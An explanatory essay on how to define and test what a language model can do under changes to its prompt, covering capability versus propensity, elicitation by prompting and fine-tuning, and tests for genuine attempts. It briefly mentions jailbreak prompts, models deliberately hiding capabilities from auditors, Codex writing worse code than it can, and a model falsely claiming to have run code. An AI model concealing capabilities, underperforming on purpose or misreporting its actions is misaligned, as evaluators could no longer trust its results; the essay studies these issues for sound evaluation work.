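# Defining and measuring what an AI model is capable of under small changes to its prompt and context

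## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

An AI model's capabilities are the things it is able to do, as distinct from what it does on a particular occasion. People claim that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do things ranging from adding two numbers to designing a new toxin, and governments have begun to rely on such claims. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act incorporate benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Most of the evidence for capabilities comes from tests, and a test result depends on how the evaluator words the problem as well as on the model.

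Suppose an evaluator asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and gets the right answer, 57. The evaluator rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" and gets 67. A third prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", and the model outputs 57. Can the model add two-digit numbers? It gave two right answers out of three, but a model that could not add might have got the third by copying 57 from the prompt, and the 67 may have been a one-off error.

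### The parts of a test

The results above are invented. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) use wordings like these in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* and provide terms for analyzing such a test.

The query is the problem before it is put into words, which here is the pair (23, 34). The prompt is the full text given to the model. The evaluator's three prompts all express the same query. A template is fixed wording with a gap for the query, so it works as a function from queries to prompts. For example, "What is x + y?" turns (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?" and (24, 34) into "What is 24 + 34?" If the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, each review is a query, and the template might be a one-line question followed by the review.

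A test also needs a success criterion, the rule for whether an output counts as doing the task. For addition, the obvious rule is that the output must equal x + y, but this leaves open whether "fifty-seven" passes, or a 57 at the end of a paragraph of working. Such details can change the result. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, seemed to get worse at programming between two updates because it had started to format its code differently and the new format failed the criterion.

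The background conditions include everything else about the test, such as the template, any worked examples in the prompt, the time allowed, and the tools available. Harding and Sharadin explain the idea with Kevin, who inspects vases to tell Ming originals from forgeries. To judge how well he does this, we need to know how good the light is and whether he may pick up a vase and feel the glaze. We need to know the same kinds of things about a language model's test to interpret its score.

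### What counts as the model

The word "model" can also mean either a neural network alone or the network together with the procedures that let it read and write text. The network is a mathematical function with a fixed set of learned numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of tokens, which are chunks of text and often only parts of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, and a sampling procedure turns the network's scores into output. Typically the procedure gives a token with score zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) and draws the next token from that distribution. T is an adjustable setting called the temperature. When it is low, the highest-scoring token is nearly certain to be drawn, and when it is higher, the other tokens become more likely. The same network can therefore answer 57 and then 67 to an identical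 prompt.

Commercial products wrap more around the network, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's first message), filters that block some inputs and outputs, and tools. If one tool is a calculator, a correct 57 may show only that the network can call a calculator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, uses the word "harness" for code that wraps around a model and controls how it runs. It describes how language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps of reasoning and verification, after which their play was reasonable. The system could then play Hanabi, but it was still doubtful that the network could do so without those additions.

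By Harding and Sharadin's convention, the model includes whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test, and anything they vary is a background condition. Because researchers vary temperatures, system prompts and even tokenizers, the model is the bare network. If a harness were so elaborate that nobody tested the network without it, the harness would count as part of a new model. Carro and colleagues use the same division in a reporting scheme, in which evaluators list the system's identity (architecture, parameters, version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it) separately from its operational context, such as the temperature, plugins and token budget.

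The convention seems sensible, but it makes the boundary of "the model" depend on how people test it. Two groups that hold different things fixed may disagree about what "the model" can do and both be right. Outsiders who test a product through its chat window also often cannot see which other components sit between them and the network.

### Competence and performance

Even when the model and the test are specified, a model can fail the test and still have the capability. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the classic version of this distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Ordinary speech is full of false starts and broken rules even though speakers know their grammar, because memory limits, distraction and plain error affect what they say.

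*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that people who test machines should adopt the distinction between performance and competence, along with the practices that accompany it in research on infants and animals. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists suspected that the cause was poor motor control, so they showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, so they did expect things to fall. The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

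Some obstacles to performance are specific to machines. Image classifiers of the 2010s would label a meaningless pattern of noise a "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict, so the odd labels may not reflect a failure of vision. For language models, the best-known obstacle is the tokenizer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the models that miscounted letters in "strawberry". If the word reaches the network as "str", "aw" and "berry", the network doesn't receive the individual letters, and the mistake is weak evidence about its reasoning.

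Good performance can also mislead. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested strong models on a family of increasingly complex ordering problems. The models did reasonably well up to a certain complexity and failed beyond it. Written-out reasoning and further training extended that range but did not produce success across the family, and the paper concludes that the models lack the competence. That conclusion may be premature, because a model can fail at high complexity if it lacks the rule or if it lacks the room to apply it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. English speakers also lose their way in sentences with enough nested clauses, and Chomsky attributed this to memory limits, which he did not count as part of competence.

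A determined defender could excuse any failure as a mere failure of performance. Firestone's examples suggest testing that excuse by naming the obstacle, removing it or imposing it on both sides, and seeing whether the failure persists, as it did in Nim's case.

### General ability and ability in one deployment

Some obstacles are deliberate. Suppose a content filter, unlike real ones, catches every harmful output of a certain type before it reaches the user. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment.

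Memorisation can sometimes be enough to do a task. If Kevin has memorised every vase that passes through one auction house, he can detect forgeries there, though he couldn't do it anywhere else. The same is true of a model that has memorised every problem it will ever meet in some job.

An evaluator asking about one deployment has to fix more of the test in advance. The test queries should resemble those the model will receive, so if most of the film reviews will be of romantic comedies, most of the test reviews should be too. The test should vary only the conditions that can change in use, which for a chatbot on a website usually means just the prompt. This narrower question is enough for a company buying a customer-service system, but anyone worried that a filter will fail, or that someone will obtain the network without it, needs to ask the general question.

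### Capability and propensity

A propensity is how often a model does something in given circumstances, as distinct from whether it can. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code when told to but doesn't otherwise. A test of its programming ability would not show whether it writes such code without being told to.

One way to distinguish a capability from a propensity is by which features of the context an evaluator has to vary. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for both. They write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where π stands for features of the context and θ for hidden properties of the system. For arithmetic capability, the relevant features are those that make the problem harder, such as the number of digits. For a propensity to help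 with something harmful, they are those that make the behaviour more or less inviting, such as whether the prompt presents the request as justified or whether the user appears malicious.

A test score can easily mix up a system's ability with its preferences. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system with a bias towards red objects that must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a much stronger preference does. The system may be able to compare the amounts correctly in both cases.

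Capabilities and propensities are modelled with different formulas. For a capability, a standard model from psychological testing sets the chance of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), θ is now the test-taker's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the item and a is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is one half at θ = b and always rises with capability. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − bₗ)) · σ(a(bᵤ − θ)), and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ, as when either too much or too little caution can ruin a bet. In their experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

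Refusal commonly hides what a model can do, because a model that declines to answer gets no marks on a capability test, whatever its ability. *PropensityBench* (2026) instead measures what a model would do if it were given dangerous capabilities, because models might conceal such capabilities or acquire them quickly.

### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin consider a naive procedure that picks one query and one set of background conditions, runs the model once, and credits it with the capability if it succeeds. They derive three requirements for an account of capability from the procedure's faults.

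Reliability is one consideration in judging whether a model can do something. A hypothetical program, UNIFORM, ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will occasionally answer 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", but nobody would say that it can add. Other things equal, the more reliably a model succeeds across a range of queries, the stronger the evidence should be that it has the capability. The reliability required depends on the capability, and for hate speech a single success may be cause for concern.

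The account must also define a capability independently of how it is tested. Scores often rise when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and "jailbreak" prompts get models to answer requests they normally refuse. Because these prompts don't change the network, Harding and Sharadin infer that the capability is also unchanged and only the way of eliciting it differs. This is persuasive for refusals but less so for worked examples, which may give the model part of the solution.

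Accidental success must not count as an ability, even when it is frequent. Kevin might sort a whole collection correctly by putting the worn vases on one side, if the forgeries happened to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin see the same kind of success in BERT, an early language model studied by McCoy and colleagues. BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, performance fell. If a shortcut worked in every possible case, Harding and Sharadin would call that an ability.

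The requirements are hard to meet together. To keep a verdict independent of the test, an evaluator has to try many prompts and allow some failures, but some of those prompts, like "Whatever I ask, output 57", will supply the answer themselves. Definitions that ask for a single working prompt have this problem, which is why Harding and Sharadin also check each success against nearby prompts. The model in the opening example might be able to add despite answering 67. The 57 it produced on instruction is no evidence that it can, and the one remaining correct answer is too little to show that it adds reliably.

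## Is one prompt that works enough?

Suppose a model gets sums wrong under nine prompts and adds correctly under a tenth. A natural conclusion is that it could add all along and the first nine prompts were poor. Several definitions of capability support this conclusion, since they require only that the model succeed under some suitable condition, however often it fails under others.

### Two definitions

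*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a set of OpenAI models that write computer programs. An appendix gives two conditions, and a model that meets either one counts as "capable" of a task X.

The first is that someone can get the model to do X with a technique that draws on what is already in the model rather than adding to it. Chen and colleagues list prompt engineering (searching for better wordings), fine-tuning (further training, on much less data than the original training used) and "model surgery", which they don't explain. Activation steering, in which researchers alter the network's internal signals while it runs, might also qualify. But steering did not work in *The Elicitation Game*, which tested ways to recover capabilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. Fine-tuning worked best in that test.

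Under the second condition, a model is capable of X if it is capable of a task Y that requires X. For example, a model that multiplies 23 by 34 by writing out the partial products has to add them at the end. The evaluator must know that the model has no other way to get the answer, such as recalling a memorised product.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally define capability in terms of prompts alone. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English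 dictionary. They call a capability hidden from a person, such as an auditor, if a working prompt exists but that person doesn't know it.

A model that writes working malware only after a little fine-tuning may have that capability under Chen and colleagues' definition but not under Greenblatt and colleagues'. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this because they want to cover what people could exploit through prompts, not what they could do with access to the model's parameters. A company that sells access through a chat window might reasonably use this narrower definition. But if the company publishes the parameters, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the narrower definition leaves out much of what matters.

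### The logical form

Harding and Sharadin state the general form of such definitions, which they call the orthodox analysis and believe most machine-learning practitioners hold. A model M can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which M reliably succeeds across the task's queries q. With r for the required success rate, this becomes:

∃B : Pr_q [M succeeds on q under B] ≥ r

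The order of the terms in the formula means that a single B must work for most queries. If the evaluator could choose a new B for each query, nearly every model would pass. "Whatever I ask, output 57" would get the right answer to 23 + 34, and "Whatever I ask, output 58" would get the right answer to 24 + 34. Even UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, would pass, because the seed of the random-number generator is a background condition and some seed makes it print 57.

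Putting B first removes these cases, because a template that always asks for 57 fails as soon as the evaluator changes the numbers. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to prompts. One such function adds the two numbers itself and inserts the total, producing "Whatever I ask, output 57" for one query and "Whatever I ask, output 58" for the next. This single strategy works for every query, yet the model only has to copy the answer. A long fixed prompt could also list the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the model would only have to look up the right line, as with the dictionary.

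Reliability is therefore not enough, and the definition needs a limit on B. Greenblatt and colleagues set one with the word "reasonable", and Chen and colleagues require that a technique not add new capabilities. Both limits are hard to apply without already knowing what the model could do unaided, which is the question in dispute. Harding and Sharadin address this by counting only successes that are attempts at the task, and they identify attempts by making small changes to the prompt.

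### Buggy code and the Codex models

Chen and colleagues used their definition to argue that Codex sometimes writes worse programs than it can. Codex learned by predicting how existing code continues, so they expected it to follow confused code with more confused code, even when it could write better code.

They tested this on 158 problems from HumanEval, their own set of programming exercises. Each problem describes a function in words, and the model's code must pass automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a single mistyped character or a count that is off by one. They then gave each problem to Codex models of several sizes in three contexts: after three other problems with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained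 bugs.

The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. The models also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues inferred from the results with correct examples that the models were capable of better code than they wrote after the buggy examples. They also called the models misaligned. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it gives the user something worse than it is capable of giving and is also capable of telling which of the two the user wants. They did not test the second condition, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach a model to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

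They also raised an objection to their own inference. Buggy code might be so unlike the training data that the model is not capable of writing good code after seeing it. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because Codex's public training code contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

That reply is reasonable, but it only makes the objection less likely and doesn't rule it out. "Codex can solve this problem" and "Codex can solve this problem with buggy code above it" are different claims. The experiment supports the first well, because an evaluator testing that claim may replace the buggy examples with good ones. To test the second, the evaluator has to keep the buggy examples and get better code some other way. Besides the examples, the researchers varied only the instruction, and that helped only a little.

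The orthodox analysis of this ambiguity goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who held that what someone "can" do depends on which facts we hold fixed. For example, Lewis said that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right larynx and nervous system. But he had never learned Finnish, so he could not speak it in the sense that matters to someone hiring an interpreter.

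### How much may a prompt contribute?

There are many degrees of help between a neutral question and a prompt that contains the answer. For 23 + 34, an evaluator might add any of the following.

| Added to the prompt | What remains for the model |
|---|---|
| "Reply with a number only." | The whole sum |
| "Work step by step." | The whole sum, including the choice of steps |
| Correct sums of other pairs | The sum, though the examples may convey the rule |
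| Instructions for adding column by column | Following the instructions |
| "3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 3 = 5." | Putting two digits in order |
| "The answer is 57." | Copying |

Few people would object to the first two additions or accept the last two. The disputes are mostly about worked examples and instructions.

A worked example may teach a model how to do a task or only tell it which task the evaluator has in mind. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example is enough to show which kind of response the evaluator wants. If the model already has the right rule among a few candidates, the example only has to select it. Otherwise the example has to convey the rule, and the model's success is partly due to the prompt.

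One check is to give the same prompt to a weaker model known to lack the capability. If the weaker model does equally well, the help in the prompt was probably enough without the capability. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret, because following instructions for column addition is also a skill, and the weaker model may lack that too.

Help can also come from outside the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on the HumanEval problems, and it solved 37.7% of them with one answer per problem. When they generated 100 answers per problem and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they instead used the automatic tests to pick an answer that passed, the figure was 77.5%. The model had produced a correct program for most problems, but the tests were needed to identify it. The 77.5%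 figure is therefore relevant to a programmer who has good tests, but someone who needs the model to choose its own answer will get much less.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

An evaluator can vary the help a prompt gives and measure the effect, rather than rule on which prompts are fair. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* for models that take images and video as well as text. They divided 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones, mapped how the smaller tasks depended on each other, and tested 12 models on more than 33,000 questions about them.

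For each task with prerequisites, they compared three conditions. The prompt gave correct answers to the prerequisites (1), gave incorrect ones (0), or gave none (∅). They define the model's capability on a task X in condition a as

Cap(X; a) = P(X is solved | do(prerequisites = a))

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the prerequisites instead of waiting to see how the model handles them. If correct answers raise the score a lot, most of the failures came from earlier steps. If the score remains low, the model has trouble with the step itself.

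Without help, the models did worst on tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive, with an average accuracy of 0.41. When given correct prerequisites, they averaged 0.72, which removed 54% of the errors and put these tasks above the spatial and temporal ones. Spatial accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.67 and temporal accuracy from 0.46 to 0.61. Much of the error on cognitive tasks therefore came from the prerequisites the models were reasoning from, although a reader who saw only the unaided scores would have concluded that the models were weakest at reasoning.

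Hu and colleagues also measured how much a single step's answer helps, as the share of failures that supplying it removes. In one task with six steps, supplying the answer to the second step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so that step scores (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.52. Across the tasks, the most helpful single answer gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. It was rarely the answer to the step that the models found hardest on its own.

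Incorrect answers lowered the scores of all 12 models on perception and spatial tasks, but 10 of the 12 did better on cognitive tasks with wrong prerequisite answers than with none. Hu and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random, so they were unlikely to contain useful facts. But the prompt included the question with each answer, and the questions may have shown the models how to break up the problem. If so, an evaluator who supplies intermediate results also supplies a plan, and the comparison with wrong answers gives a rough idea of how much the plan alone helps. It is rough because the correct answers often came with markings on the image, such as boxes around objects, and the wrong ones never did.

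These results also make Chen and colleagues' second condition harder to use. Under that condition, we infer a capability for X from success at a task that requires X, but models sometimes reached the right final answer after receiving a wrong answer to a supposedly necessary step. The final answer doesn't show whether they ignored the wrong answer and worked out the step themselves or solved the task without that step.

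Scores with correct prerequisites also need careful interpretation. One of the ten tasks is to sum the dice in a picture. If the prompt gives the number on each die, the model only has to add, and success no longer shows that it can read the dice. The method measures what the model can do with certain help, so it is best to report that help along with the score.

### Does light fine-tuning reveal a capability or add one?

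Lewis could have become an interpreter with enough lessons, but that would not have shown that he already spoke Finnish before taking them. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues address it by requiring that fine-tuning use much less data than the original training. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their definition and note that it can expand what a model can do.

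Codex is a clear case of training that added a capability. GPT-3, the general language model that preceded it, solved none of the HumanEval programming problems, while Codex solved 28.8% after training on 100 billion tokens of code. Chen and colleagues also compared models that started from GPT-3 with models trained from scratch. The models that started from GPT-3 learned faster but ended up no better, so the ability to program seems to have come almost entirely from the new data.

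At the other extreme, very small changes to a network can have large effects. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits per parameter, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. It seems very unlikely that such a small change could create a complex skill from nothing.

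Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its fine-tuning data. Before each training example, they record how badly the model predicts the correct answer. The cost in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer, so an answer with a probability of 1/64 costs 6 bits. They add up these costs over n examples and subtract what n new examples would cost the fully trained model:

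EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

EDL stands for excess description length. Here ℓ is the loss on the correct answer yᵢ given the input xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters just before it trains on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models both start at 6 bits per answer. Model A drops to 1 bit after a single example and stays there, while model B improves by 1 bit per example until it also reaches 1. Over six examples, A's total is 11 bits and B's is 21. Subtracting the final model's 1 bit per example, or 6 bits in all, leaves 5 bits for A and 15 for B. They end up equally good, but B took three times as much information from the data, which suggests that A already had most of what it needed.

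As training examples are added, the number of bits per example can fall or rise. Donoway and colleagues associate a steady fall with drawing out an existing capability and an initial rise with teaching a new one. A's figure falls from 5 bits if training stops after one example to about 1.7 if it stops after three, while B's rises from 1 bit to 2. Donoway and colleagues also report that after they taught models a related skill, such as multiplication, a task that had shown the initial rise showed the steady fall instead. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, because the researchers knew what the models had already learned. *Bits That Count* (2026) uses the same measure and finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

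EDL has limits as a test. It depends on the training method, so comparisons are only meaningful if the method stays the same. Models also pick up an answer format quickly, which can be mistaken for starting to learn a new skill or bringing out one they already had. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

An evaluator also has to judge the number of bits against the task. A few hundred bytes cannot hold a French dictionary, so if that much training makes a model translate well, the vocabulary must already have been in the model. But they could hold a short rule, such as one for reversing the letters of a word. The same reasoning applies to prompts. "Imitate a professional translator" is far too short to contain the dictionary, but any prompt has room for the two-digit answer to a sum. An evaluator therefore has better grounds for crediting the model with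 the success if the added text is short and stays the same across many queries.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

To show that a model has a capability, an evaluator needs to find one condition that meets the definition. To show that it lacks the capability, the evaluator has to establish the negation:

∀B : Pr_q [M succeeds on q under B] < r

The claim that a model can't do a task covers every permitted condition, and nobody can test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but a strange prompt sometimes works where sensible ones don't. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that there might always be a hard-to-find prompt that leads to better performance. An evaluator who claims that the model can do the task still has to argue that its success was reliable and that the prompt didn't supply it.

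*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a behaviour that ordinary prompts missed. On the paper's test prompts, a Qwen model showed no sign of claiming to have run code that it had not run, but an earlier large-scale search by other researchers had found prompts that made it do so. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, though a larger search might have.

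Kane and colleagues looked for evidence that didn't depend on finding the right prompt. They fine-tuned the model separately on examples of each behaviour, updating only 5% of the trainable parameters, and compared the results with updating all of them. The limited training produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims about running code and none of it for the other two behaviours. This contrast disappeared when they trained all the parameters, because the model then learned all three behaviours, and when they trained too few for it to learn any. The experiment concerns propensities, since the model could produce all three kinds of text. Still, if a similar contrast holds for capabilities, a model's failure to learn a task from light training would be some evidence that it lacks the capability, when a failed search for prompts leaves doubt.

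To claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, developers need both a low score and some reason to think that their method would have found the capability if it were there. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses what would justify treating the results of two methods as upper limits on capability. One method is to prompt a model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and the other is to fine-tune a model for the dangerous task itself.

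The task is easier when B covers only a few conditions. Some customer-service systems give users a fixed menu of questions and insert the chosen one into a prompt that users can't change. An evaluator can run every question many times and conclude with some confidence that the system won't do a certain thing in that deployment, even if the same network might do it with a different prompt.

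## How can nearby prompts show that a success is not a coincidence?

Harding and Sharadin count a success only if it was an attempt at the task, which excludes copied answers and other coincidences. Their account adapts the old philosophical idea that what people can do depends on what they would do if they tried.

### Ability and trying

In its simplest form, the conditional analysis of ability is that someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume suggested a version of this idea in 1748, and G. E. Moore took it up in the early twentieth century.

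*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) explains what the analysis adds to the view that "can" expresses mere possibility. Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board, announces that she can hit the bullseye. Nothing about her or the room makes a bullseye impossible, yet we hesitate to agree with her. Requiring the success to be a normal event doesn't explain our hesitation, because Susie can also say "The world is everything that is the case", and a small child is about as unlikely to say that as to hit a bullseye. She would say the sentence if she tried, but trying to hit the bullseye doesn't ensure that she would hit it.

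Philosophers soon found cases in which someone would succeed if they tried but still lacks the ability. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. Roderick Chisholm raised a similar difficulty. In one variant, a man in a coma would walk if he tried, because he would have to be conscious to try, but he can't walk now. J. L. Austin raised the opposite problem with a golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses, though we still say she was able to make it.

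To handle these cases, Mandelkern and colleagues propose that a person S can do X if and only if there is some action A, "practically available" to S, such that S would do X if S tried to do A. A and X may differ. For example, a man who tries to breathe normally for five minutes will probably breathe oddly, but he will breathe normally if he tries to write a paper instead. Taking a red sweet is not practically available to Lehrer's man, so he cannot take one.

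What someone can do depends a lot on what they know. Suppose Lizzie may press only one of 100 buttons, and one of them wins a prize. She doesn't know which one, so we hesitate to say that she can win. Someone who knows that one of 100 prompts works, but not which, is in much the same position. The model may be able to do the task even though this person can't get it to, so Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it.

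According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the repair is incomplete because whether an action is "practically available" to someone is itself a question about ability, and Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain availability in other terms. In *Agentive modals and agentive modality* (2024), Kearl and Wallace argue more broadly that the best recent conditional accounts, like the original one, take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They doubt that any conditional account will succeed.

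Other philosophers explained abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, instead of using a conditional. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile even though it would not break if struck, and an ability might likewise remain when something prevents its use. But *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that this approach shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

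Some of these objections matter less to an evaluator. The objection that an account presupposes some ability is serious if the account is meant to explain what ability is, but Kearl and Wallace accept that an account of when claims about ability are true may presuppose some. The cases of the sweet and the putt are more troubling because the simple analysis gets them wrong, and similar cases arise for language models.

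### Attempts by a language model

A language model may not try in the way a golfer does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether such models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Harding and Sharadin avoid the question by giving "trying" a minimal meaning. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, and they say it doesn't matter whether this is really trying.

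Their definition adds this condition to the orthodox analysis. A model M can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which, reliably across the task's queries, M succeeds if its output is an attempt. Written as a probability, with r again for the required success rate, this becomes:

∃B : Pr_q [M succeeds on q under B | M attempts q under B] ≥ r

To find the best explanation of an output, Harding and Sharadin compare what rival explanations predict in slightly different circumstances. If a model produced 57 by adding, it should produce 58 when the 23 becomes 24. If it copied the 57 from an instruction, it should produce 57 again. They turn this into a behavioural test with two conditions:

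1. The output changes under task-altering changes to the prompt.
2. The output stays the same under task-preserving changes.

Neither condition requires the output to be right. Suppose a model's totals are always ten too high. It answers 67 to 23 + 34 and 68 to 24 + 34, and still answers 67 to the first problem when the evaluator replaces "+" with "plus". These answers are wrong, but they are still attempts at addition. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar point about a map of Toronto. A traveller who lines up the map's compass rose backwards will get lost in a consistent way, and the map still explains their route.

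The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" should fail the first condition. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and leaves the instruction alone, a model that follows the instruction still outputs 57. The evaluator can also test the rival explanation directly by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number and checking whether the output changes to match.

In Harding and Sharadin's other example, the prompt tells the model to answer every question with a random number from 50 to 60 and then asks for the same sum. The model again outputs 57. This time they expect the second condition to show that this is a coincidence, because the model will probably pick a different number when "+" becomes "plus". If it picked evenly among the eleven whole numbers in that range, the probability of repeating 57 would be 1/11 for one rewording and 1/1,331 for three rewordings in a row.

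The evaluator must change the right part of the prompt. The prompting strategy described earlier computes each total itself and inserts it into the instruction. If the evaluator changes the query to (24, 34) and lets the strategy write a new prompt, the new instruction is to output 58, and the output changes as it would if the model were adding. The evaluator can detect the copying only by changing the query while holding the instruction fixed.

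If the prompt lists all 8,100 two-digit sums, a model that looks up the answer will pass both conditions, since it finds a new line when the numbers change and the same line when only the wording changes. The evaluator could test for this by putting a false entry in the list, such as 23 + 34 = 61, and seeing whether the model repeats it. But an evaluator would think of this check only after suspecting that the model was using the list. The two conditions therefore work best for comparing particular explanations, and an evaluator who has not thought of the true explanation may never make the change that reveals it.

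### When a different problem has the same answer

A model that adds perfectly can fail the first condition as worded. If the evaluator changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, the query is different but the answer is still 57, so the model correctly gives the same output and fails the condition.

The simplest fix is to apply the first condition only to changes that alter the correct answer. This matters most for tasks with few possible answers. If the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, replacing one positive review with another should not change the output, so the evaluator has to substitute a negative review to test this condition.

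Repairing the condition by requiring the new output to be correct would be a mistake. Only outputs that succeed on the altered query would then count as attempts, so the test would miss incompetent attempts. The model whose totals are ten too high would count as not adding at all.

Changes that keep the correct answer the same are still useful for ruling out particular rival explanations. A model that multiplied whenever it saw a plus sign would answer 782 to 23 + 34 and 816 to 24 + 34, and would keep its answer under rewording. It would therefore pass both conditions, although multiplication is one of the explanations Harding and Sharadin want to exclude. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 distinguishes addition from multiplication, even without checking whether the answers are right, because the sum stays at 57 while the product goes from 782 to 792.

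A more general fix follows from Harding and Sharadin's own definition. The evaluator writes down what each explanation predicts for a set of nearby prompts, allowing for occasional mistakes, and chooses the explanation whose predictions best fit the outputs. The two conditions are a quick version of this comparison.

### Models that sample their outputs

The conditions also assume that a model gives one output per prompt, but most models sample their answers. Suppose a model answers 23 + 34 with 57 in 90% of runs and 67 in the other 10%. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if the answer changes once after a rewording, sampling alone may be the cause.

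For such a model, the test should compare distributions of answers. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes that what a model would have produced for a different prompt follows the model's ordinary output distribution for that prompt, whatever it happened to produce for the first one. An evaluator can therefore study alternative prompts by running the model on each of them many times.

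One standard measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. With this measure, the two conditions become:

1. The distance is large between the original prompt and one that alters the query and its correct answer.
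2. The distance is small between the original prompt and one that only rewords it.

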